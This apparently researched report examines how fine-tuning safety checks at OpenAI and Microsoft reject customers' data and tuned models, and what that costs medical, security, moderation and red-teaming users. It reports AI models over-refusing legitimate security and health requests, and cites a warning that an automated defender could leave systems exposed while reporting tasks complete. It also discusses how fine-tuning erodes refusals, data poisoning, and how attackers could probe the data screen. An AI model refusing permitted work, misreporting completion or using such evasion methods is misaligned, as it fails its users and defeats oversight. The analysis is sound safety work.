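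This is a likely explanation for some of the rejections, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it for any of the cases described here. The best evidence comes from experiments. *Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service on 1,000 samples of ordinary computer code. The share of harmful coding requests that the model fulfilled rose from 12 to 48 percent. The model still fulfilled no harmful requests for ordinary text, so a check using only those requests would have found nothing wrong.

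In the same experiment, GPT-4o mini complied with 92 percent of requests to translate harmful text before any tuning. If a check included such requests and judged tuned models by a fixed threshold, customers could be blamed for a weakness the model already had.

Cleaning the data doesn't reliably prevent the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues ranked harmless examples by how closely their effect on the model's weights resembled that of harmful training, then tuned versions of a Llama model on the 100 examples that resembled it least. These models still gave unsafe answers to 53 to 71 percent of harmful requests, depending on the ranking method and the model's earlier safety training. The models were small and underwent full fine-tuning, which does more damage than LoRA. OpenAI doesn't say which method its service uses.

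The training method can matter even when the good answers stay the same. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs*, a customer describes tuning GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without trouble. The customer then reused those answers as the preferred ones in preference tuning, which trains a model toward preferred answers and away from rejected ones, and the job failed at the end. Either the method or the 1,000 added rejected answers could have made the second model less safe.

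Very narrow training can also make a model look unsafe when its answers are merely useless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes models tuned on multiple-choice science questions, where every correct answer is a single letter. Some of them also answered harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labeled many of these replies unsafe, although they contained no harmful information. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27 to 49 percent for the most accurate version of one Qwen model and from 7 to 36 percent for a larger one, and the grading error probably accounts for much of the increase.

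A customer who fine-tunes a model to sort support tickets could run into the same problem. It is unknown whether OpenAI's or Microsoft's grader makes this mistake. The researchers recommend measuring how coherent the answers are as well as how safe, or rewriting the safety questions in the format of the customer's task.

### Thirteen chances to fail

OpenAI blocks a model that fails any of 13 categories. If a harmless model had a 1 percent chance of failing each category, and the categories were independent, its chance of passing all of them would be 0.99¹³, or about 0.878. The check would therefore block about 12 percent of such models.

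The assumed 1 percent chance of failing each category is plausible. In the earlier invented example, with 200 questions in a category and a threshold of 5 percent, a model whose true rate of bad answers is 2.5 percent has about a 1.3 percent chance of giving at least 11 bad answers and failing the category. Most harmless models probably give bad answers less often than that in most categories. If their chance of failing each category were 0.1 percent, the check would block only 1.3 percent of them.

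Correlation between categories lowers the figure. If a model that failed one category always failed the other 12 too, the check would block 1 percent of harmless models instead of 12 percent. The real rate is presumably somewhere in between, since several of OpenAI's categories overlap. If the three categories for hate and harassment always failed together, and so did the two for self-harm, the two for sexual content and the two for sensitive data, a model would have eight independent chances to fail, and the check would block 7.7 percent of harmless models.

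The strength of the correlation depends on why models fail. Chance failures should be close to independent, because bad luck on the questions about violence doesn't make bad luck on the questions about propaganda much more likely. A faulty grader could affect every category at once. Real losses of safety seem to be uneven across categories. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that tuning on specialized subjects weakened models' safeguards much more in some subcategories of harm than in others, and Jan and colleagues' code-trained model got worse at refusing code requests but not text requests.

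A provider that adds categories without adjusting its thresholds will therefore block more harmless models. To block only 1 percent of harmless models with 13 independent categories, it would have to keep the rate of wrongful failures in each category below 0.08 percent, or about 1 in 1,300.

### How much safety scores vary

The most detailed evidence on noise comes from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), which tested 150 checkpoints of tuned models. The researchers used two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They removed the safety-related questions and cut both datasets to 14,624 examples. They then tuned each model on each dataset five times with LoRA, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Each run made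 five passes through the data, and the researchers saved a checkpoint after every pass, for a total of 100. The other 50 checkpoints came from Llama models tuned on answers that Llama itself had written.

The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. A grading model marked whether each answer substantially helped with the request, and the harmfulness score is the share of answers that did.

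The researchers first tested models five times each at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. Scores generally varied more for tuned models than for untuned ones. One tuned Llama model answered a racist request with a reprimand in one run and fulfilled it in another.

Changing the seed produced further variation. Tuning made every combination of model and dataset substantially more harmful, but by different amounts. The widest gap among many comparisons was between Llama models after four passes through Dolly, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. These models had the same data and settings, so a customer could not have predicted which would do worse.

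The tuned Llama models were also more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. But the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no clear difference for the Mistral models.

With more training, harmfulness either rose or stayed at its raised level. But *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers and a new colleague, found that safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then improved. Stopping early could therefore leave a model at its least safe point, which casts doubt on one customer's advice in the February 2026 forum thread to use fewer passes to preserve refusals.

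The models fine-tuned on Llama's own answers were far less harmful than those fine-tuned on the original, human-written ones. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mostly from the new content rather than the fine-tuning process. This supports the idea that models stop refusing as they learn a new way of answering.

These results don't translate directly into rejections by OpenAI or Microsoft. Models with harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 would both fail any sensible check. A different seed would change the outcome only for models near the pass threshold.

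Fraser and colleagues also tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. On average, these models were safer than the untuned one, perhaps because OpenAI adds its own safety measures, but their safety scores varied widely between seeds. One job's log records that a working safety check took 13 minutes and 10 seconds.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the noise completely. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that rerunning the same model under the same conditions changed between 1.0 and 4.3 percent of the verdicts on whether it had refused. This happens because the computer processes requests in batches, and a different batch slightly changes how it rounds the calculations. Nearly equal numbers of verdicts changed to and from refusal, so this noise would rarely matter unless a model was within a few answers of the threshold.

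### When the provider's test changes

The data-analysis customer's case from October 2025 is close to a controlled experiment. The customer retrained on a dataset that had passed before, using the same seed and settings, and the new model failed. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the customer asked whether something had changed at OpenAI.

The reply mentioned an update but didn't say whether the problem lay in the questions, the grader, the thresholds or the software that ran the test.

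A fault at OpenAI is a more likely cause than noise, because the customers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* got almost the same reply about the check's breakdown that month. Noise could still explain the result if the older model had only just passed. The customer's models may not even have been graded as unsafe, since the post says only that they were "failing," which could also mean that the test crashed.

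Customers have reported similar inconsistencies in the data screen. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer describes starting two jobs at the same time with files that were identical except that one labeled its standing instructions "system" and the other "developer." One job finished and the screen blocked the other, although OpenAI had accepted all of the data in earlier jobs.

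The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* could tune GPT-3.5 on a dataset that OpenAI refused for GPT-4.1 mini and several other newer models. The moderation endpoint had flagged none of the examples, even at a very low cutoff of 0.001. OpenAI may have deliberately screened newer models more strictly, in which case the different results are not a malfunction. Like the other forum posts, these two show that such rejections happen but not how often.

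A provider can also have good reason to change its test, for example to catch harms that the previous version missed, and an unchanged model may then get a different result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Llama-3.1-8B models tuned on school mathematics were less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful requests. Both are reasonable tests, but a customer whose model passes one and fails the other cannot know that the different questions caused the failure unless the provider announces the change.

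### Which failures would a retest fix?

A retest would clear most models that failed because of a temporary fault, once the provider had repaired it. It would also clear many that failed by chance. The table uses the same invented category of 200 questions and 5 percent threshold, and assumes that the second test has new questions:

| True failure rate | Chance of failing one test | Chance of failing two in a row |
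|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 18% | 3% |
| 6% | 66% | 43% |
| 10% | 99% | 98% |

A second test clears nearly all the failed models whose true failure rate is well below the threshold and almost none of those well above it. It works less well for models near the threshold. A model with a true failure rate of 6 percent should be blocked, but a second test raises its chance of release from 34 to 57 percent. A larger second test would separate these models better but would take more computing.

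Retesting also prevents most of the false failures caused by checking many categories. In the example with a 1 percent chance of failure in each of 13 independent categories, repeating only the failed ones would reduce the share of harmless models blocked from 12 percent to 0.13 percent. This works only if the failures are due to chance. If a grader consistently misreads one-letter answers, a harmless model that gives them will fail again, so a repeated failure doesn't prove that the model has become unsafe.

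The surest way to tell whether a failed check reflects a real loss of safety is to put the same questions to the original model and read some of the failed answers. If the original refused and the tuned model gave usable instructions, the loss is real. If the tuned model produced a stray letter or an irrelevant plan, the grader probably misjudged the answer. If both models failed, tuning may not have caused the problem, although the provider could still have good reason to block the model.

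Retraining is a poor substitute for retesting. It produces a new model, which may pass either because it is safer or by chance. Repeated retraining also makes it more likely that an unsafe model will pass. If a customer trains three models on the same data and each has a true failure rate of 6 percent, there is a 71 percent chance that at least one will pass.

When the loss is real, the customer has to change the training. OpenAI advises customers to look up which categories failed and add training data for them. A small amount may be enough, since 50 safety examples restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments even after tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. The examples should probably match the customer's task, because Jan and colleagues found that training on refusals of ordinary text requests usually didn't help with harmful translation and classification requests.

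This remedy could help a model pass the second check but cause the training file to fail the first, the data screen. A customer in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* warned that OpenAI may reject a file that contains harmful requests, even if every answer is a refusal. A provider could avoid this by adding its own approved safety examples to the customer's data.

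## What do wrongful rejections cost medical, security and red-teaming customers?

A customer whose training file contains a few stray violent passages can delete them and try again. A company whose product has to recognize threats or talk to people about suicide can't do this, because the flagged passages are the examples the model learns its task from. It may have to settle for an older model, or fine-tune and run an open one itself.

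No provider appears to publish rejection rates by field, so outsiders can't tell whether medical or security customers fail the checks more often than others. Researchers have measured how often models refuse legitimate requests in ordinary use. Those figures show which subjects models treat as dangerous, but not how often providers reject tuning jobs.

### Medicine and mental health

In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, an OpenAI customer describes trying to tune a "harmless personal therapy Assistant" from a July 2024 model, probably GPT-4o mini. OpenAI rejected the job under its usage policies. When the customer gave ChatGPT the same instructions and entered the prompts from the training file one at a time, it "responded wonderfully." The moderation endpoint didn't help the customer find the problem. The customer gave up and wrote that they could never recommend the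 service to clients, so OpenAI may have lost other projects as well.

ChatGPT's good answers don't prove that the rejection was wrongful. ChatGPT wrote its own replies, while a data screen also has to check the replies that the customer wants the model to learn. OpenAI's rejection notice refers to "too many" violating examples, and a customer who tries prompts one at a time can't see whether the total would be too high. But the experiment suggests that the untuned model, with a good prompt, could do much of the assistant's work.

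Therapy data conflicts most obviously with the rules on self-harm. One of the 13 categories in OpenAI's model check covers expressions of intent to self-harm, which therapy clients sometimes voice. Therapy data may also conflict with the vaguely defined "advice" category. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three moderation systems on 258 counseling transcripts. OpenAI's endpoint flagged 2 percent of the material and Google's ShieldGemma 1 percent, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28 percent. About nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags fell under "Specialized Advice," a category that treats medical, legal and financial advice as unsafe. If OpenAI's advice category is similar, routine counseling could be enough to fail it.

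The systems also missed most of the counselor responses that the researchers had marked as harmful. OpenAI's endpoint flagged 9 percent of them, ShieldGemma 3 percent and Llama Guard 34 percent. A therapy company that cleans its data with one of these tools could therefore delete harmless examples and keep harmful ones.

Researchers who only want to classify distressed writing have the same problem as companies that want to reply to it. In *Mental health training data warning*, a research student describes trying to tune babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, on 800 posts to identify the root causes of people's mental health problems. The file failed OpenAI's moderation check. The student couldn't just remove the kind of language that had apparently caused the failure, because most of the posts contained it.

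In *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification*, Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani (2026) avoided a rejection but had to settle for an older, weaker model. They tuned GPT-3.5 to extract signs of depression from online posts because GPT-4 and other newer models had stricter limits on tuning with text about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The tuned model did well on this narrow task, and its score for word overlap with reference summaries rose from 0.60 to 0.91.

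For a second version with different categories, the researchers had only 30 labeled posts, too few for tuning, so they put examples in the prompt instead. Six examples raised the overlap score from 0.53 to 0.83. This suggests that a rejected customer can sometimes recover much of the benefit of tuning with a better prompt. However, the two versions had different tasks, and the second test was very small.

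That substitute works only if the untuned model answers, and it usually does on ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) collected 3,600 answers to open-ended questions from each of four models, 400 in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent of the questions, o4-mini refused 0.03 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o, an older model, refused 0.44 percent, or about 16 questions, and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu.

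Refusals appear to have been more common in *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tested models' knowledge of UK public health information. GPT-4o scored 91.8 percent with refusals left out and 80.7 percent with them included. If each refusal counted as a wrong answer, GPT-4o refused about 12 percent of the questions. The same calculation gives 5 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and zero for GPT-4.1. The two studies' different figures for GPT-4o suggest that the refusal rate depends heavily on the questions and the setup.

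*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* notes that refusals of safe questions are rarely measured in medicine, and cites a test in which one model declined 102 of 250 neurosurgery exam questions while another attempted them all. It also describes a gentler alternative to refusal, used in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When the model's filters detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they send it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user whose request is wrongly filtered still gets an answer, but not from the model they chose.

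Safety checks probably wrongly reject questions about suicide and overdose more often than medical questions in general. *CLINIC* (2025), a set of tests for medical models, includes questions that sound alarming but are clinically routine, such as a request to define the lethal dose of morphine. *The Goldilocks Zone* tested several older systems on 30 suicide-related queries. ChatGPT showed a policy-violation notice on 17 of them, although it gave supportive answers to 29. GPT-4 showed the notice on 11, and an institution's own version of GPT-4 showed it on none. The two GPT-4 systems presumably used much the same model, so the difference between them probably came from the filters around it.

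A medical customer who can't get a hosted model tuned can also use an open one. *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* ran Google's open model Gemma 3 locally, which also protects patients' privacy. But tuning doesn't guarantee a better product. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026) found that models specialized for mental health gave worse answers than the models they came from, with repetitive phrasing and sometimes stray Chinese characters in English replies. Specialized models that refused more often also tended to do worse on ethics, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a therapy model is responsible.

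### Security

Security work conflicts mainly with OpenAI's category for illicit acts. Microsoft's data screen covers four types of harm, which don't include crime or hacking, so a file of malware examples might pass Microsoft's screen and fail OpenAI's.

Defenders and attackers often need the same information. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan private code for common vulnerabilities, which could come from the code's owner or from someone planning a break-in. It proposes judging requests by their technical complexity, possible harm and benefit to defenders, including how often legitimate users are likely to make them.

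The best measurements of refusals come from a competition in which students defended live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 legitimate requests that the students made to language models. The models refused 12.2 percent of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 6.6 percent. All three models date from 2024, and the students used them for ordinary chat, without tuning.

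The rates were highest for some of the most useful tasks, but the method inflates them. The researchers' software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "potentially malicious," which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. Three of the researchers also labeled 200 answers by hand. The software called 100 of those answers refusals and the people 70, and they agreed on 160. It follows that 35 of the software's 100 refusals were not refusals, and that it missed five real ones among the other 100. The last column of the table applies those error rates to each task:

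| Task | Reported refusal rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% | 31% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% | 26% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% | 19% |
| Incident response | 18.9% | 16% |
| All requests | 12.2% | 12% |

The adjustment is rough because the software probably made more mistakes on some tasks than on others. Campbell and colleagues call their refusal rates upper bounds. That seems right for hardening and malware analysis, but the adjustment hardly changes the overall rate, because the software missed about as many refusals as it wrongly counted.

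Students who explained that they were authorized got more refusals. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the others. When the researchers removed the explanations from those requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. They suggest that the models may have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers often make them too.

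An automated defender may have nobody to reword a refused request or do the task by hand, as a student could. Campbell and colleagues warn that it could leave a system exposed while reporting its task as complete. Security companies therefore have good reason to want a tuned model that refuses less. But the model check is designed to catch a loss of refusals, and a security company could fail it even if its training data contained no attacks, since harmless code alone weakened refusals in Jan and colleagues' experiment.

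The main substitute for a rejected fine-tuned model is an open model. Llama 3.3 was the most helpful of the three models in the competition even without tuning, and a company that runs it can tune it without anyone's approval.

### Content moderation

A content-moderation classifier needs harmful training examples to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless content. If every example is harmless, a model can get a perfect training score by always answering "harmless", and it will then miss every threat. *PAM* (2025), a method for building such classifiers, therefore generates both answers that comply with a policy and answers that violate it. A few obvious cases aren't enough, because the hardest examples, such as a news report that quotes a threat, lie close to the boundary.

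Wrongful rejections can also harm moderation customers, as when Microsoft's data screen blocked Ayala's violence classifier in February 2025. According to the error message, the 70 flagged lines were in the validation file, which holds the examples a customer sets aside to measure the model during training. Deleting those lines would have removed the most violent cases, leaving Ayala's organization unable to measure how the classifier handled them. If the organization had also removed such cases from its training file, the classifier would not have learned from them.

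Ayala asked whether the organization's approval to modify content filters could extend to the checks on its training data, but the forum page shows no answer. It seems inconsistent to trust a customer with looser filters on a working model but not with the data for a classifier. Microsoft may have separate teams or rules for the two systems, or it may consider training riskier because a filter can be turned back on at any time, while a tuned model keeps what it has learned.

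An untuned model is a poor substitute if it refuses to process the material. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), GPT-4o mini refused 144 of 487 items in a hate-speech detection test. The researchers counted every refusal as "hateful." That is reasonable in an experiment, but a website that did the same would remove any harmless post the model refused to classify.

Open models avoid the refusals but don't necessarily make good classifiers. Kim and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B to recognize harmful counseling. It caught 51 percent of the harmful responses, more than any of the three general moderation systems, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on harmful and acceptable responses) was only 0.58. It must therefore have flagged about 35 percent of the acceptable responses.

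### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an enemy would. A bank might want a fine-tuned model that writes thousands of hostile messages to find out which ones get past its customer service chatbot. To be useful, the model has to write threats, scams and manipulative requests whenever the bank asks.

Such a model fails a refusal test by design, because the bank is paying for a model that complies with harmful requests. Adding examples of refusals to the training data would make the model useless to the bank. Loosening the pass threshold wouldn't help, since a threshold loose enough for the bank's model would also let through a criminal's. The rejection follows the provider's rule correctly, and is wrongful only if the rule should have an exception for testers.

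A rejected customer can tune an open model instead, which takes equipment and some expertise. For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tuned 24 open models with up to 72 billion weights. Each took three to nine hours on up to four professional graphics cards. A security company can afford that, but the bank would be testing its chatbot with attacks from a model that may be weaker than the ones real attackers use.

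### Datasets that researchers could not use

Research papers are better evidence than forum posts because they describe the data and report both successful and failed fine-tuning jobs. For *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), DiSorbo, Ju and Aral asked 303 people whether they would bend a rule in each of ten everyday situations. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has set a price limit of $10, but the cheapest flour costs slightly more. The researchers then tried to fine-tune GPT-4o on the yes-or-no answers, using a separate dataset for each situation.

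OpenAI accepted four of the ten datasets. The six it rejected covered the flour, university admissions, business loans, food stamps, pizza delivery, and running a red light to help someone who had collapsed. OpenAI didn't say which examples caused the rejections. The researchers guess that the red-light dataset failed because it involved physical danger, but that can't explain why the flour dataset failed. The data screen may have rejected datasets for answers that approved of breaking a rule, although the accepted datasets contained such answers too.

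The researchers also tried training on people's explanations. They submitted only 50 answers for each situation to reduce the risk of rejection, and OpenAI accepted five datasets, including the one about flour. Google accepted all ten in both forms, with all 303 answers, for tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash. Switching providers therefore fully solved the problem for these researchers, at least for getting the data accepted. A 60 percent rejection rate on harmless data is high, but it comes from ten similar datasets in one study and is weak evidence about customers in general.

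A rejected customer may also be able to tune on a related dataset that passes. In this study, untuned GPT-4o's rate of refusing exceptions differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. Tuning on explanations reduced the gap to 15.9 points for the situation in the training data and to 23.6 points for other situations. Tuning on an accepted dataset therefore brought most of the improvement that tuning on data for the intended situation would have.

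Bowen and colleagues encountered the model check while studying data poisoning, the addition of harmful examples to otherwise harmless data. OpenAI blocked all eight versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that the researchers had tuned on book excerpts mixed with a few answers to harmful requests. These rejections were correct, but they prevented the researchers from measuring how harmful the blocked models were.

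The check also blocked three of the four models that Bowen and colleagues had tuned on book excerpts alone. GPT-4o passed once and failed once on this kind of data. Tuning on the books may have weakened the models' refusals, but the researchers found it hard to understand why OpenAI blocked a GPT-4o tuned only on books and passed one tuned on the same kind of text plus some politically biased news.

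Customers may risk having their accounts flagged as well as their jobs rejected. While Fraser and colleagues were testing fine-tuned GPT-4o mini models, OpenAI emailed them to say it had flagged their account for generating text for "Political Campaigning." If a provider went further and suspended an account, the customer could lose every project on it. Fraser and colleagues nevertheless call OpenAI's safety measures "appropriate and responsible steps."

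### The case for rejecting these customers anyway

A provider can't see what a customer intends to do with a model. A file of annotated malware looks the same whether it comes from an antivirus company or a criminal, and a criminal can write "for security research" at the top. One student in the cyber defense competition asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student's purpose was legitimate, but someone attacking a hospital could have made nearly the same request.

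Even an honest customer can lose control of a model. A dishonest employee, or a thief with the bank's access key, could use the bank's attack-writing model against real people. The model may write thousands of scam messages before the provider notices the misuse, if it ever does.

Mental health products can do harm even when their developers mean well. Fortune (2025) interviewed the founder of Yara AI, a therapy app, who had shut the company down because he considered it too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems. Illinois had banned AI therapy that August, and the founder said this made it harder to raise money, because the company would have had to show that it wasn't carelessly exposing itself to liability. A provider that tunes and serves a therapy model has reason to worry about liability too.

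But a specialized model can be safer than a general one. *Beyond Simulations* reports a benchmark in which Ash, a model built for mental health support, gave harmful answers to 0.4 percent of prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 12 to 44 percent for three versions of GPT-5. Adding the sentence "This is for a presentation" raised Ash's rate to 10 percent, slightly below the lowest GPT-5 rate. A provider that rejected every therapy dataset would block some models that are safer than its own.

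Rejecting honest customers also does little good if attackers get through. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can use models without safeguards, while defenders at ordinary companies usually can't. A data screen may also flag the wrong examples. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* reports that OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged nothing in most of the paper's attack datasets. In one dataset where 1 percent of the examples were malicious, the endpoint flagged only harmless ones, including a passage that begins "Death is a funny thing."

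Providers have much more reason to reject an attack-writing model than a classifier. A thief would gain little from a model that only labels posts as violent or not violent, and the model check can test whether it will do anything worse. A provider could let moderation customers through the data screen and rely on the model check, provided its grader can handle one-word answers. An attack-writing model would fail that check even if its owner were honest, so the provider would need another way to establish trust, such as vetting customers before giving them access.

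## What are rejected customers told, and how can they appeal?

A rejected customer needs to know what to change, or whom to ask for an exception. OpenAI's and Microsoft's notices only partly explain what to change, and neither company's guide to its safety checks describes an appeal process. Customers have instead taken their cases to support staff and public forums, mostly without success.

### What the notices contain

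OpenAI tells customers more after a failed model check than after a failed data screen. It lists the categories the model failed and directs customers to its model spec, a document on how its models should behave, for help in choosing new training data. It links to the May 2024 version.

The short training-file notice gives two possible reasons for the rejection but no category, count or line number. Older posts quote a version that calls the file "invalid," and newer posts quote one that calls it "unsafe," but the reasons are the same. OpenAI may once have told customers more, since a customer complained in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* that the company was "no longer" identifying the lines that violated a category.

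After both checks, Microsoft tells customers which types of harm it found. Its notices also have a space for the offending lines, but customers report that it was empty. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, copied a notice that ends with "violence:". Ayala's notice, from four months later, gives a count of 70 and has a heading for sample line numbers, but the post shows no numbers under it.

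| Check | What the notice contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data screen | Two possible reasons | Category, count, lines |
| OpenAI's model check | Failed categories | Failed answers |
| Microsoft's data screen | Harm types, sometimes a count | Lines, in at least two cases |
| Microsoft's model check | Harm types | Failed answers |

A specific reason for rejection is useful to customers only if somebody can explain the rule behind it. In March 2025, Microsoft rejected a customer's training data because it contained CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, Lin (2025) asked whether the threshold had changed that month. A Microsoft support moderator, apparently guessing, replied that OpenAI had "likely" made its detection stricter and recommended checking OpenAI's documentation.

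### Cleaning a file by guesswork

OpenAI's support staff advise customers to check their data with the moderation endpoint before uploading it. Many customers have done this and still had their files rejected. One of them, in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, removed the 17 of 900 examples that the endpoint had flagged, and OpenAI rejected the other 883. Another removed every example that the endpoint had marked in any category, and OpenAI rejected the remaining 6 percent of the file.

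A third customer got a file accepted only after cutting it from 120 lines to 15. The customer used a script, posted in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, to remove every line that scored above 0.001 in any category, then deleted a few lines about politics by hand. OpenAI accepts jobs with 15 examples but recommends 50.

Some of these cases are weak evidence of a wrongful rejection. If the endpoint flagged 94 percent of a file, the file probably contained a lot of what the data screen is supposed to catch. The script that reduced 120 lines to 15 also removed duplicates, so harmful content may not account for all the missing lines. Because of a bug, Cohen's script never uses the cutoff of 0.001 that it sets, so it removed only the conversations that the endpoint flagged at its normal setting. The customer who removed 17 examples has a stronger case, because the endpoint had flagged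 less than 2 percent of the data.

The endpoint's results don't reliably predict whether a file will pass the safety check. One customer's file failed with no score above 0.12, while another customer had successfully tuned a model on some examples that the endpoint had flagged. In one thread, removing every example with a marked category worked for one customer but not for another.

The mismatch is less surprising because the endpoint was only one of the data screen's two parts in 2023. The notice's second reason also concerns what the file would teach a model, which may not be visible in any single line. Qi and colleagues' ten obedience examples contained nothing toxic, so a customer could check every line of such a file without finding the problem.

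Customers are left with trial and error, and several have split their files and uploaded the pieces to find out which would pass. If a single bad example were enough to block a file of 900, repeated halving would find it in about ten uploads. But OpenAI's notice refers to "too many" bad examples. If a file contained 20 of them and the limit were 15 (both numbers are invented), both halves of a random split would almost certainly pass, and the customer still wouldn't know which lines to remove. This may be why some customers could tune on small subsets but not on the whole file.

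Testing the 900 examples in batches of ten, the smallest file OpenAI accepts, would take 90 uploads. At five minutes each, that is seven and a half hours of work, or about $350 at the $47 hourly wage used earlier. Each batch that passes also starts a training job, which the customer has to cancel or pay for. A batch with one bad example might still pass.

### A researcher asks for an exemption

The fullest account of an attempted appeal comes from an academic studying how well language models classify political discourse. The researcher tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on examples that included political debate and some crude language. OpenAI rejected the file, although it had accepted the same task for GPT-3.5.

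The researcher wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who recommended reviewing the data, removing anything problematic and using the moderation endpoint. This advice didn't help much, because without the deleted examples the researcher could no longer fairly compare the tuned model with others, and it wasn't clear whether the data screen would allow any flagged examples.

After the researcher replied, OpenAI support encouraged them to try again. The researcher then used a different dataset, SemEval 2018, a public benchmark which they said tests whether models can recognize a tweet's stance on an issue. OpenAI rejected it with the same notice. Because the benchmark is public, OpenAI's staff could have examined it without access to the researcher's private data.

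OpenAI's online support then recommended asking for an exemption by email. The researcher did so, and almost three weeks later had not received even an acknowledgment. The last post in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, apparently also by the researcher, reports that neither the researcher access team nor the safety specialists had replied in a month. The researcher access team may have been the wrong one to ask. The Researcher Access Program gives academics up to $1,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reviews applications only four times a year.

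Other customers in the thread suspected that OpenAI was rejecting anything political. One had failed to fine-tune a model on election campaign emails. A complete ban is unlikely, because OpenAI released a model that Bowen and colleagues had trained partly on politically biased news. Political tweets can also be hateful, so the screen may have applied its rule correctly to the researcher's data. If so, the rule was too broad, as it was for Ayala's project, because the researcher only wanted to classify the tweets.

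Customers with other kinds of data have had little more success. The customer who had taught a model a small programming language asked OpenAI to exempt the model. OpenAI's staff referred the customer to email support, where an AI system replied about the bill. The customer with the rejected therapy assistant found no way to appeal. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer posted the numbers of two rejected jobs and asked OpenAI's staff to look at them, but no answer appears in the thread. Customers whose problems OpenAI solved privately have less reason to post, so the threads can't show how often appeals succeed.

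The forum works better for reporting a broken test than for disputing a decision about a dataset, because one repair helps every affected customer, while someone has to read each disputed dataset. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the reply about OpenAI's update also invited customers to report further problems in the thread.

OpenAI's customers also have little time left to appeal. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026, and in July to organizations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. A customer whose only tuned models had failed the model check couldn't have used one, so it presumably lost the chance to try again. A customer rejected in early December 2026 has about a month before OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs.

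### Would better notices help attackers?

OpenAI's guide doesn't explain why the training-file notice is so short. A likely reason is that a detailed notice would show attackers how to get past the data screen. An attacker could upload 100 versions of one harmful example in a single file, receive a list of the versions that were caught, and then use the others. With only a pass or a fail for the whole file, finding the versions that get through might take dozens of uploads.

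This is a good reason not to publish a complete list of flagged lines, but a weaker reason to withhold everything else. An attacker already knows which examples are harmful, while an honest customer often doesn't. Anyone can also get line-by-line scores from the moderation endpoint, and most of the attack datasets in the auditing-agent study passed that check anyway.

Naming the category would probably tell attackers very little. OpenAI already does so after the model check, and Microsoft does so after both checks. An attacker who has filled a file with instructions for violence learns almost nothing from the word "violence." An honest customer learns where to look, or gets evidence that the screen made a mistake, as when OpenAI flagged a programming language for harassment. A rough level of severity would also help the customer decide whether to fix a few lines or give up on the dataset.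 An exact score would be riskier, because an attacker could use it to find which small changes lower the score.

Showing customers a sample of the flagged lines is a reasonable compromise. Suppose the provider shows five randomly chosen flagged lines after each rejection. An honest customer with 17 flagged lines would need at most four rounds to see them all, and would often recognize the pattern after the first. An attacker with 100 versions of a harmful example would learn that five had failed, but not which of the other 95 had passed. The attacker could learn more by uploading the file repeatedly, so the provider would have to limit how many samples each account receives.

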